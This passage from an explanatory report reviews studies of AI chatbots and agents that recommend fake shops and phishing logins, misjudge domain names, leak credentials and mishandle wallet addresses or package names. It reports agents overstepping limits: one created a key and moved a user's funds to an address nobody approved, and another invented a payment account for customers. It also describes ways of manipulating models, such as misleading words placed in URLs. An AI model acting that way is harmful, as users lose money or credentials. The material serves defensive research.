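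*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the test covered 6,795 answers. Asking three chatbots 15 questions about each of 151 brands would give that total, with 2,265 answers from each chatbot. If Podqi divided the answers equally, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site, and about 5% recommended one.

Most of the warnings came from ChatGPT, which warned about the risky sites in 24% of the answers where it showed them. Assuming an equal split, that would be roughly 43 of the 55 or so warnings in the whole test, and Perplexity and Gemini together would have warned in only a few percent of their risky answers. Gemini showed the fewest risky shops, but on these figures a shopper who saw one there could not count on a warning.

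Results were worse for smaller brands and for questions about a brand's regional websites. Both findings fit the earlier results on rare facts. A small brand has fewer genuine pages to compete with a fake, and if a brand has no site for a region, a fake one has no competition.

Scammers also exploit retailers that have closed. ChatGPT has recommended sites that copy the former websites of well-known brands to steal shoppers' banking details, according to findings by the scam-checking service Ask Silver that Landymore cites. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) also reported Ask Silver's warning about fake shops in AI answers. A model may treat the brand as a real shop because years of genuine articles and reviews describe it as one, and the company that would have objected to the copy no longer trades.

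The 15%, 8% and 4% do not measure how often shoppers lose money, because Podqi's definition groups sites that only collect card numbers with knockoff sellers, which may deliver a product. They also don't describe shopping questions in general, because a person who asks which running shoes suit flat feet isn't asking for a brand's website.

### Fake login pages

A fake bank login page can do more damage than a fake shop because it can give a criminal access to the whole account instead of one payment. In 2025 Netcraft told Perplexity that a bookmark had stopped working and asked for the Wells Fargo login address. Netcraft reported that the first link went to a phishing page imitating the bank, and the real site appeared further down.

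The page was on Google Sites, a free service that lets anyone publish under a Google address, so a reader who checked the registrable domain would have found google.com, which Google controls.

Netcraft ran a larger test in June 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, with questions such as how to access an account online. The four products gave 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. About 49 answers (1.7%) included malicious links, and about 58 of the links (0.28%) were malicious. Perplexity returned more malicious links than any of the others.

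In one answer, Copilot's first link was another phishing page imitating Wells Fargo. Answers contained seven links on average, and a user who wants to log in will probably try the first. Netcraft also found that an AI search product recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of the retailer Kohl's.

The 1.7% is well below Podqi's figures, but neither result shows that the other is wrong, because the tests differ in almost every way. Netcraft asked about very large companies and counted malicious links, while Podqi included small brands and counted sites that merely sell imitations.

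Netcraft says the danger changed from invented domains in 2025 to live criminal sites in 2026. The comparison is weak, because the 2025 test used models without web search and the 2026 test used products that search. The results probably differ more because of the switch from memory to search than because of any change between the two years. Search products could already lead people to live phishing pages in 2025, when Perplexity returned a fake Wells Fargo page.

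### Compared with ordinary search

Gizmodo points out that scammers planted fake support numbers in Google's ordinary results for years before AI answers existed. Finding such numbers in AI answers therefore doesn't show that AI has made the problem worse. To show that, researchers would need to ask an ordinary search engine and an AI product the same questions on the same day and compare how often each gives a false number or site. Neither Podqi nor Netcraft reports such a comparison.

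The closest evidence is a Fudan University study that Netcraft summarises. It found that search engines with language models filter out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search rankings, but that material designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. This suggests that AI search is less resistant to the newer methods. Netcraft doesn't give the original rate, however, so the doubled rate may still be small.

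The case that AI answers make a false number more convincing is stronger. An ordinary results page shows several sites with their names, and a reader may notice that one result is a PDF on a museum's website. An AI answer can give the number in a single sentence, with the sources behind small links. Lasker argues that people have learned to distrust links in emails but trust a phone number when an AI product presents it as fact and several sources agree. Podqi's 57% also supports this, since an ordinary list of links contains no advice to buy.

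There is little evidence about what users do with these answers. Globes says that 92% of users accept AI answers without checking them, but names no study. GB News' *Millions tricked into calling fake customer service numbers, Virgin Media O2 reveals* reports a survey by the phone company in which one in eight people in the UK had come across fake customer service numbers online, and about one in five were unsure whether the numbers they had found were real. The survey covers search results and chatbots together, so it doesn't show which misleads people more.

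Search companies also have better information than the open web for many of these questions. An expert quoted by Security Boulevard says Google Maps and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts, are more reliable sources for business phone numbers. If she is right, some of these errors result from a product design choice. Google could take the number from a maintained record, where it has one, and use the model only to write the sentence around it.

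## How models judge links they are given

A model also has to judge identifiers that other people supply. A user may ask it whether the link in an email is safe, or tell an agent to follow the link and log in.

### The part that someone had to register

To find out who controls https://help.example.com/contact, a reader starts with the hostname, help.example.com, which is the part between the double slash and the next slash. A hostname ends in a suffix under which people can register names, often a single label such as .com, though it can have two, as in .co.uk. The suffix and the label before it make up the registrable domain, here example.com. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) calls this the most relevant part of an address for detecting phishing, because it typically identifies the website behind the link.

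The holder of a registrable domain controls everything to its left, so a stranger who held accounts.test could create example.com.accounts.test without asking ExampleCorp. They could also put any words after the slash. A brand name inside the registrable domain proves little, since a stranger can usually register a name that contains one. To show that a link is the brand's, its registrable domain has to exactly match one the reader already knows belongs to the brand. Even an exact match isn't enough on sites where anyone can publish, such as Google Sites.

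Software with a current list of domain suffixes can find the registrable domain by a fixed procedure. A language model instead reads the address as text, including any words that somebody has put there to influence the model.

### Names that vouch for themselves

Chiba and colleagues measured how much phrases such as "not-phishing" sway a model's judgment of a domain name. For each of 64 brands, they made up a domain containing a misspelling of the brand, then added one of ten claims. Five of the claims denied a risk, and five claimed approval, such as "official".

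Adding words to a name makes it longer and odder, which could change a model's answer whatever the words mean. The researchers therefore paired each claim with a control that had the same number of letters and hyphens, such as "not-archived" for "not-phishing" and "optional" for "official". Five open models judged each name separately, deciding whether to raise an alert. The prompts varied in wording, in how they laid out the name, and in whether they gave the brand and its official domain. The models made 622,080 judgments in total in September 2026.

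The main measure is the alert-rate gap, the alert rate for names with control words minus the rate for names with claims. If a model flags 80 of 100 names with control words and 60 of 100 names with claims, the gap is 20 percentage points. A negative gap means the claims made the model flag more names.

Wording shifted Llama 3.3 70B's alert rate sharply in both directions. When the model had the brand's official domain for comparison, words denying a risk cut its alerts from 90.2% to 44.8% (45.3 points before rounding). When it had neither the brand nor the official domain, words claiming approval raised its alerts from 32.3% to 98.0% (65.6 points before rounding). Perhaps the model had learned that phishers tend to use words such as "official". The effect of words claiming approval shrank to about one point when the model also had the official domain.

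These two figures don't describe models in general. With the official domain supplied, the gap for denials was at most 1.4 points in Gemma 3 27B and 5.6 points in gpt-oss-20b. Without any brand information, denials cut alerts by as much as 89.2 points in Gemma 3 12B and raised them by as much as 28.4 points in gpt-oss-20b.

The gaps also depended on the prompt. When Llama had the brand's name but not its domain, three wordings of the same task gave gaps of 23.3, 50.9 and 64.5 points. Splitting the address into labelled parts, which should help a model find the registrable domain, removed Llama's gap for claims placed in front of that domain but raised one of Gemma 3 12B's gaps from 23.8 to 51.9 points.

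The measured effect depended on the control phrase. In one setting, "not-phishing" cut Llama's alerts by 73.4 points compared with a neutral phrase of the same length, but slightly raised them compared with "not-archived". The reduction therefore came from something the two "not-" phrases share rather than from the denial of phishing.

The artificial names all followed one pattern under .com, nobody registered them, and the models received no web page or ownership record. The pattern could also have belonged to a genuine test site for developers, so failing to raise an alert wasn't necessarily a mistake. The gaps therefore don't measure how often real phishing links would get through. A model that flags everything has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't show that a model is a good detector either. Gemma 3 4B flagged between 16% and 100% of the brands' real domains, depending on the setting.

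A program that compared registrable domains would treat "not-phishing" and "not-archived" identically, because neither name is the brand's official domain. Llama had the official domain in its prompt but still changed its answer for many brands, which suggests that the meaning of the words in the address influenced its judgment.

### Whose domain is it?

A domain that differs from the official one may still belong to the brand. Companies register misspellings of their own names so that phishers can't use them, and they buy new domains for products and regional services. The text of a misspelled domain therefore doesn't show whether the company or a phisher owns it.

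In June 2026, Mashood and Nabeel asked four models yes-or-no questions about whether domains belonged to particular brands. For each of 36 brands, they used up to 50 domains that the brand owned and up to 50 that it didn't, mostly lookalikes.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the brand's own domains to which the model answers "yes").

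$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

From memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.947 and a recall of 0.114, which gives an F1 of 0.20. Nearly all its "yes" answers were right, but it missed almost nine in ten of the brands' domains. Mashood and Nabeel calculated F1 for each brand separately and averaged the results, and they call this average macro-F1. (The term more often means an average over the types of answer.)

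The four models scored a macro-F1 of 0.18 to 0.37 from memory. They scored 0.77 to 0.86 when they could look up WHOIS registration records, which give the registrar, registrant organisation and creation date.

Without records, the models mostly answered "not owned" and so rejected 74% to 92% of the brands' own domains. They seldom accepted a domain that the brand didn't own, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for only about 0.5% of them, but a program that always answered "not owned" would keep phishers out just as well. That answer is a sensible guess when a model has no information about an odd-looking domain. However, a security product that acted on it would block customers from a company's real sites.

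These poor scores are compatible with the earlier finding that models know most brands' official domains, because knowing a company's main domain doesn't help much in judging whether the company also bought a misspelling of it.

Web search didn't reliably help. It slightly raised the scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered those of the other two models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 0.22 to 0.13. This was partly because the search tool timed out on up to a quarter of calls in some settings. A better tool might help more, but a search would probably find little about a domain that a company bought only to keep it from phishers.

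The improvement from WHOIS registration records partly reflects how the test was made. Mashood and Nabeel had used the same kind of records to decide which domains each brand owned, so a model with WHOIS access could often see the evidence behind the correct answers. Some brands also hide their names in these records. Even with WHOIS access, the models rejected between a fifth and a third of the brands' own domains.

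### Links that come with a reason

Links usually arrive in messages that give a reason to open them, and *MalURLBench*, from January 2026, imitates this. Its 61,845 test cases combine real malicious sites from public blocklists with ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel or checking the weather. Each link contains misleading words outside the registrable domain. An attack succeeds if the model's written reply accepts the link, even if the model never opens it. The 12 models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the links, despite instructions to look out for attacks.

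These rates overstate the danger from an ordinary bad link, because the researchers strengthened attacks that rarely worked. If a model accepted fewer than 10% of the links in a situation, a program rewrote the disguises until they worked better on that model. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest final rate, 32.9%, but it averaged about 14% over the ten situations before the rewriting. The models are old. The test included no legitimate links, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

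Links containing a written claim about the site succeeded more often (71.5%) than links imitating a well-known address (60.9%). The researchers suggest that models saw the well-known addresses in training and can sometimes notice when an imitation has the wrong structure.

They also trained a small model on 280 labelled links to act as a filter. In the nine situations it hadn't trained on, it accepted about 17% of the malicious links, compared with 98% before training. General-purpose guardrails had missed nearly all the malicious addresses in *Scam2Prompt*, so training on addresses evidently helps. But the filter learned to recognise these disguises, so it would have nothing to detect in a stranger's domain with an ordinary spelling and no disguise.

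A model's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models judge 2,000 synthetic emails under ten sets of instructions. GPT-4o mini let through from under 1% to 97% of the phishing emails, depending on the instructions. One of the more successful sets had models check whether the link's domain matched the sender's. With it, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

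One person can control both the domain an email is sent from and the domain it links to, so a match between them doesn't show that the email is legitimate. GPT-4o mini caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails where the two matched. Of the explanations models gave for letting such emails through, 98% were consistent with treating the match as a sign of legitimacy. A search product makes the same mistake when it counts four pages by one scammer as four separate sources.

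The check also flags legitimate emails, since honest senders often link to other companies' sites, for example to share a document. GPT-4o mini blocked 72 of 100 such emails. The low false-alarm rate in the main test was possible because sender and link matched in 98.4% of its legitimate emails.

### Agents that hold passwords

An agent that misjudges a link can leak a password as well as give bad advice. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models login details for 15 fictional services and asked them to log in through a link. Half of the 512 links were genuine, and the rest led to login pages with something wrong in the address or connection. The researchers ran everything on their own machines.

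Claude Sonnet 5 leaked account information in 19.9% of the phishing runs, the lowest rate. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 31.2%, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 40.6%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 49.9% and Llama 3.1 8B in 76.7%, the highest rate.

Two of the eight kinds of phishing link tested something other than how well models read hostnames. One used the service's correct hostname over an unencrypted connection, which someone on the network could intercept, and every model leaked in more than 80% of those runs. The other displayed a certificate warning. Excluding these two kinds, the average leak rate ranged from about 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was 43%.

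Some models did much better when the address misspelled the service's name than when only the ending was different. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 9.4% of runs with a misspelled name, but in 43.8% of runs with the right name and a different ending, like example.org instead of example.com. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash had similar differences, while GPT-5.6 Luna did equally badly on both. An agent can catch a misspelling by comparing the address with the name on the page, but nothing it can see shows that the ending is wrong.

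The services were fictional, so no model could have learned their official domains in training. The researchers gave models the official domains in half of the runs, either in the prompt or through a tool that checked addresses against them. This lets readers compare the effect of advice with the effect of information. The table gives the share of phishing runs in which each model leaked something.

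| Model | No guidance | General advice to be safe | Official domain, with an instruction to compare | Address-checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 53.6% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 59.4% | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 70.3% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 75.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
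| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.5% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 62.5% |

General advice made little difference, and two models leaked slightly more with it. Telling the models the official domain cut leaks by more than half in all five commercial models. It also reduced the share of genuine logins that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to attempt from 25.5% to 1.0%. The two Claude models still leaked in about one run in eight, and the same share of phishing runs used the correct hostname without encryption. They may therefore have caught nearly every false hostname once they knew the real one.

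One would expect this if the agents lacked a fact, but not if they had it and failed to use it. However, the test guaranteed that they lacked it. With a famous brand, an agent might remember the official domain and need only a reminder to compare the link with it.

When users asked it to check the link first, Claude Sonnet 5 leaked in 7.8% of phishing runs, compared with 32.8% for a neutral request. But it also failed to complete 51.6% of genuine logins, compared with 1.0% for a neutral request.

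Agents leaked less when the user asked them only to sort an inbox and didn't mention a login. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of phishing runs but left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent could avoid a phishing link and still do what the user needed by using a genuine address from its records or an old email. GPT-5-mini did best, succeeding in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test but also failed to reach the genuine site in every case.

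### When the page gives the fraud away

Agents are better at spotting fraud that they can read on the page. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them. The scams succeeded in 11% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with four other models in between. Across all six models, sites that asked for a payment succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 2% for those that asked for passwords, card details or wallet access.

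GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 6% of the credential phishing sites in Wu and colleagues' study, but it leaked credentials in half of the directed phishing runs in *CredLeakBench*. Of the several differences between the tasks, the most important is probably how visible the fraud was. Every scam site in Wu and colleagues' study displayed a sign of fraud before the final step, though they had to add the sign themselves for about half of the sites. In *CredLeakBench*, the wrong address was often the only sign.

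The agents in *ScamWorld* apparently relied little on addresses. Hiding the address from three of the models hardly changed how often the scams succeeded, and only 3.2% of the responses that detected a scam cited the address alone. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

The agents often had evidence of a scam and didn't act on it. In 45% of the runs where a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request cut the scams' success rate by 24 percentage points in the three models tested, but also lowered the task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points.

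The password-manager company 1Password reports a similar effect from its own benchmark, where a 1,200-word security guide reduced six models' critical failures from 65 to 2. Reminders therefore seem to work when the model already has the evidence, but much less well when it doesn't know the official domain.

A good score on familiar attacks may not hold when the attacks change. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) found in *AgentPhishing* that six agents caught every phishing email from old public collections, but four of nine other agents caught fewer than 10% of emails adapted to agents' behaviour.

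### Would a stronger model help?

Stronger models probably judge addresses better. In *MalURLBench*, larger models tended to accept fewer malicious links, though DeepSeek V3.1 accepted about 85% of them, compared with about 51% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. In *CredLeakBench*, the two small open models did worst. Most of the studies used older or cheaper models, so the best current ones may well do better.

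Even old models can recognise many phishing addresses. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026), Grok 3 classified 94% of 10,000 addresses correctly after seeing six examples. Half of the addresses were phishing and half were legitimate. Many criminals evidently use addresses that look suspicious, and a model can learn the signs. Litvak got a much worse result in an experiment that showed only the addresses without the emails, with false alarms on 33% of the legitimate ones. The studies used different models and addresses, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

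It is less clear whether newer models are better at judging who owns an address. In Mashood and Nabeel's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below the older Sonnet 4.5, both from memory and with registration records. The records raised every model's score by far more than the gap between the best and worst models. Better reading of addresses can't replace those records, because an address doesn't show who registered it.

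## Wallet addresses and payments

A wallet address, unlike a web address, contains no words for a model to judge, rightly or wrongly. On Ethereum, one of the most widely used blockchains (public payment ledgers that many computers maintain together), an address is "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal digits, each a numeral from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f.

*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains how wallet software creates an address. The software picks a random secret number, the private key, and calculates a public key from it. It then runs the public key through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length, and keeps the last 20 bytes as the address. Nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the address. The calculation doesn't use the owner's name, so the address reveals even less than a bank account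 number, which often identifies the bank.

To pay somebody, the holder of a private key signs a transfer, and the network adds it to the ledger. No bank can recall it, so the money normally comes back only if the recipient returns it. Some tokens have an issuer that can block an address. After the largest theft in Tsuchiya and colleagues' data, a payment of $20 million, the issuer of the dollar-linked token USDT blocked the thief's address within an hour. That kept the thief from moving the money, though a block doesn't by itself return it to the victim.

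### Checksums

A checksum lets wallet software notice many copying errors before it sends anything. Bitcoin's older address format uses a scheme called Base58Check, which Rosetta Code's *Bitcoin/address validation* sets out:

1. Put a version byte in front of the 20-byte hash of the public key, which makes 21 bytes.
2. Apply the hash function SHA-256 to those 21 bytes, and then again to the result.
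3. Add the first four bytes of the second result to the end, which makes 25 bytes.
4. Write the 25 bytes in an alphabet of 58 letters and numerals, without 0, O, I and l, which look too much alike.

The sender's wallet turns the address back into 25 bytes, repeats the hashing on the first 21, and compares the result with the last four. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so a random error passes the check about once in 4.3 billion times (Cook, 2025, *Probability of typing a wrong Bitcoin address*). A failed check doesn't show which character is wrong.

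Ethereum addresses originally had no checksum. *ERC-55* (Buterin and Van de Sande, 2016), usually called EIP-55, added one without making addresses longer. It stores the checksum in the capitalization of the letters, which Ethereum otherwise ignores. The software writes the 40-digit address in lowercase and hashes that text. It then capitalizes each letter in the address if the digit at the same position in the hash is 8 or higher. For example, one of the specification's test addresses begins 5aaeb6 in lowercase and 5aAeb6 with the checksum, because only the second "a" of the four letters shown has an 8 or higher at its position in the hash.

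The specification gives the chance that a mistyped address passes as 0.0247%, or about 1 in 4,000. The figure follows from the alphabet. A random hexadecimal digit is a numeral 10 times in 16, and a numeral can't reveal an error. It is a letter 6 times in 16, and a letter has the right case by luck half the time. For 40 digits the chance is therefore

$$\left(\frac{10}{16}+\frac{6}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40}=\left(\frac{13}{16}\right)^{40}\approx 0.000247$$

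A random error is about a million times more likely to pass this check than to pass Bitcoin's. An address written entirely in lowercase has no checksum.

Suppose ExampleCorp emails a customer its wallet address, and the customer types a 3 instead of a 4. The altered address has an unrelated hash, so about half the letters now have the wrong case and the wallet rejects the address. If a stranger instead replaces the address in the email with his own and the customer copies it correctly, the wallet accepts it, because the stranger's software capitalized it by the same procedure. The check tests whether an address's capitalization matches its hash, not whether the address belongs to ExampleCorp.

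The address can also belong to the wrong network. Ethereum's *Add chain id to mixed-case checksum address encoding* proposed including the network's chain ID in the checksum, because a wallet can't otherwise tell a main network address from a test network address.

Tsuchiya and colleagues found 681 payments over two years, totaling $5.5 million, that had apparently gone to mistyped addresses. About 85% of the mistyped Ethereum addresses were a single edit away from the intended one. If a checksum misses 1 in 4,000 typing errors, users would have had to make about 2.7 million errors for 681 to pass by chance, so most of these addresses probably had no checksum, or the software ignored it.

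The hardware wallet maker Trezor says in its documentation that its software rejects an address with a wrong checksum and warns the user about a lowercase address that has never been used. This should catch most addresses that a person mistyped or a model made up. But the warning comes with a button that converts the address to its checksummed form, which gives even a wrong address a correct checksum.

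### Lookalikes in the transaction history

Wallets often shorten an address to its first and last few characters, and many users copy a recipient's address from their transaction history. Address poisoning exploits both. An attacker generates addresses until one begins and ends like an address the victim has paid, then creates a transaction that puts this lookalike into the victim's history. The victim may later copy the wrong entry. The lookalike is a real address with a valid checksum, and the attacker holds its key.

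| Study | Blockchain | Period | Poisoning transfers | Payments to lookalikes | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Ethereum | July 2022 to June 2024 | 17.4 million | 1,738 | $79.3 million |
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Binance Smart Chain | July 2022 to June 2024 | 252.7 million | 4,895 | $4.5 million |
| Dau and colleagues | Ethereum | November 2022 to May 2025 | 56.4 million | 4,209 | $166.3 million |

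Tsuchiya and colleagues counted the most attempts, 270 million against 17 million addresses, and 6,633 successes that cost victims $83.8 million. Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, but the two totals overlap, so they can't be added. Tsuchiya and colleagues counted only payments in a few dollar-linked tokens, while Dau and colleagues included Ethereum's own currency and a hundred tokens over a longer period. Where Tsuchiya and colleagues' study overlaps with an independent one, *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (2024), the two detectors produced almost identical loss totals of about $76.8 million.

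A few very large payments account for much of the losses. On Ethereum, about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, and the median loss was about $2,160, but the average was more than $45,000. One payment of about $70 million in May 2024 would make up more than 40% of Dau and colleagues' total. The thief later returned the money, according to a news report cited by Tsuchiya and colleagues, so the total overstates what victims ultimately lost. *Even Wang Chun Wasn't Immune* (Yael, 2025), written for the wallet maker OneKey, reports that another victim sent almost $50 million to a lookalike address in December 2025.

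Careful users often send a small test payment first. The victim of the $70 million theft seems to have done so, and the test went to the right address. Within minutes the lookalike address appeared in the victim's transaction history, and about an hour later the victim sent the main payment to it. The security company Blockaid says attackers now watch for test payments. A test is still useful if the sender then pays exactly the same address, but not if they pick a similar one from their history.

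Neither study separates payments by people from payments by AI agents, so these figures don't show how often a poisoned history would deceive an agent.

### Can models copy an address?

An agent that writes out an address character by character could also miscopy it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of the same letter. Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's.

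Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested three of the same models and got much worse results, with accuracy often well below 50% on longer inputs. They deliberately chose strings with repeated passages, such as sequences of zeros and ones and readings from a simulated oscillation. When they increased the repetition in 1,000-character strings, accuracy fell.

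Both groups explain the failures in a similar way. A model seems to copy a string by finding where the last few characters it wrote occur in the original and writing whatever comes next, rather than by counting its position. If those characters occur in several places, it can continue from the wrong one. A random 40-digit address has only about a 1% chance of repeating any four-digit sequence, so a single address should be easy to copy.

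This is encouraging but indirect, because neither group tested wallet addresses, which mix numerals, capitals and small letters. Guo and colleagues also ran just 50 trials for each length and type of string. Even 50 correct copies out of 50 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, which is far too high for payments. The most relevant test would put an address and its lookalike in the same history and ask the model to copy the real one. The two begin with the same digits, and that kind of repetition causes trouble elsewhere, but no one knows whether it would here.

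### What has gone wrong when agents pay

There is little direct evidence about agents and wrong addresses. Nobody appears to have documented a case of an agent losing money by inventing or miscopying a wallet address.

The closest case of an invented payment identifier comes from a small shop that Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. A limit on the agent's own spending would not have helped, because the customers would have made the payments.

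Cobo's *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* describes an agent that moved money to an address its user hadn't chosen. The agent had to buy some tokens and ran into an obstacle, so it generated a new private key, sent $2 from the user's wallet to the matching address, and bought the tokens from there. It left the tokens at that address, and the user saw a balance of zero. The agent had created a valid address without permission rather than confusing two addresses, so a checksum test would not have caught the problem. Cobo sells wallet software for such agents.

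In the best-known loss, a trading bot sent the wrong amount to the address it meant to pay. In February 2026, a user on X asked the bot, Lobstar Wilde, for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain) to treat his uncle's tetanus, and included his wallet address. The bot sent him its entire holding of a joke currency. According to *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For* (Noelle, 2026), this was about 53 million tokens, or 5% of all that existed.

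Reports value the tokens at between $250,000 and $450,000. The lower figure comes from *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026). The recipient reportedly sold them for only about $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at once.

The bot's maker, Nik Pash (pashpashpash), writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that an error forced him to start a new session, which erased the earlier conversation. According to SolanaFloor's summary of his later explanation, the bot still had its long-term notes but no longer knew its wallet balance or where its tokens had come from.

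An attacker can also manipulate an agent into paying or handing over something, as when agents paid the scam sites in *ScamWorld*. In the 2024 case involving code that ChatGPT wrote, the victim's script gave away the wallet's private key, so checking a recipient's address would not have prevented the theft.

### Safeguards in wallets and payment software

Saved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation each stop a different error. A wallet that pays only addresses its owner saved earlier rejects invented and lookalike addresses, provided the owner saved the right one. But an agent could still send far too much to a saved recipient, and a bot like Lobstar Wilde couldn't work with such a list because it gave money to strangers. A limit on each payment would have stopped that bot's transfer, but not Cobo's $2 payment.

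Whether human confirmation catches a wrong address depends on what the person compares. Most victims of address poisoning presumably approved the payment themselves, with at least part of the address on the screen. Yael recommends keeping an address book and checking the full address on a hardware wallet. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that wallets show more of each address, hide suspected poisoning transfers, and ask for confirmation before a payment to a lookalike address.

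Software must detect lookalike addresses before it can hide them or warn users about them. Tsuchiya and colleagues tested their detector on known cases from another research group, and it found 5,681 lookalikes, missed 164, and raised no false alarms. The test used past transactions, so it shows that software can recognise most lookalikes but does not measure how many users would heed a warning.

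Companies are already giving agents access to wallets. In March 2026, Trust Wallet released a kit that lets agents make real transfers on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets, according to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a trial measuring how many wrong payments such rules prevent.

Another approach is to make the loss recoverable when a payment goes wrong. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed framework called ARS, under which a service's fee stays in escrow until someone verifies the work. That suits an agent that writes a report, but an agent that trades currency needs the user's money before anyone can check the outcome. For those tasks, the framework includes optional underwriting, in which a third party charges a premium and reimburses the user if the agent fails. To set the premium,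 the underwriter would have to estimate how often agents fail, but there are no published rates for wrong wallet addresses.

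## Checks that software can make

Software can check whether an identifier is correctly formed, whether it exists, how old and reputable it is, and who controls it. The first two checks are easy to run and rarely wrong, but most of the identifiers they catch could not have harmed anyone.

A form check compares the string alone with the naming rules. Churilov applied the rules of PyPI and npm to 2,749 distinct names that at first looked invented, and 231 of them (about 8%) broke the rules, for instance by containing a space. Nobody can register such a name, so rejecting it does little more than spare the user an error message. The checksum in a wallet address is more useful because it catches typing errors that would lose money, but neither check can detect that a well-formed identifier belongs to a stranger.

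An existence check sends a package name to the registry, which returns a record or an error. Churilov's recheck took 14,821 requests, at no more than one a second per site, and none failed. Avoiding false alarms is harder, because a module's name can differ from its package's, as with cv2 and opencv-python. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, six models wrote 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks, and every apparently missing name was a mismatch of this kind. After the researchers added a list of 15 such pairs, the check found no invented packages. Modules that come with the programming language also cause false alarms, since no registry lists them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, counting these modules as inventions raised the measured rate of invented packages for Python by up to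 9.4 percentage points.

At the rates Churilov measured for Python, more than 40 of those 1,134 programs would have included an invented package. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. They were built around well-known libraries, whereas many of Churilov's requests described what a package does and left the model to name it.

### When an invented name becomes real

An existence check looks up a package name in the same registry as the package manager, so it rejects only names that would fail to install anyway. If a model invents a name and someone then uploads malware under it, the check will pass the name the next time the model writes it, when the user needs a warning.

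An existence check adds almost no security just before an installation. It is more useful when the model writes the code, because it keeps invented names out of project files and instructions, where they can remain for months before somebody registers them. Even in November, a check would have rejected all but 25 of the 2,282 names that the models in Churilov's study invented in April.

To catch a fake package that has been registered, software has to look at the package's record, which may include the date of the first upload, the number of releases, the author and a link to the source code. The record can only make a package more or less suspicious, because a new honest package can look the same as a new malicious one and the publisher fills in most of the details. An attacker can add an author's name and a link to someone else's project in a few minutes. The date is harder to fake, but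 an attacker can register a name and wait for the package to age.

An ownership check needs a trustworthy record of who holds the identifier, such as the registration records that helped every model in the test by Mashood and Nabeel. For a package, the best record is often the project's own website, if the user didn't get its address from the same model. Some registries also let publishers attach a signed statement showing which code repository a package came from, but a squatter can sign one for his own repository. Even a correct match gives no protection if someone has hacked the owner's account or put malware into another package that this one depends on.

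### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Other methods try to stop the model from writing a wrong name. For repositories, Spira and colleagues suggest a fetch tool that won't run until the assistant has searched.

In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies for invented Python packages. For retrieval, they took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had a model write questions that each package could help answer. This gave 65,000 short statements about what packages are for, and software added the five most relevant to each request. For self-checking, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were real and let it try again up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on 560,000 answers from which they had removed every invented package.

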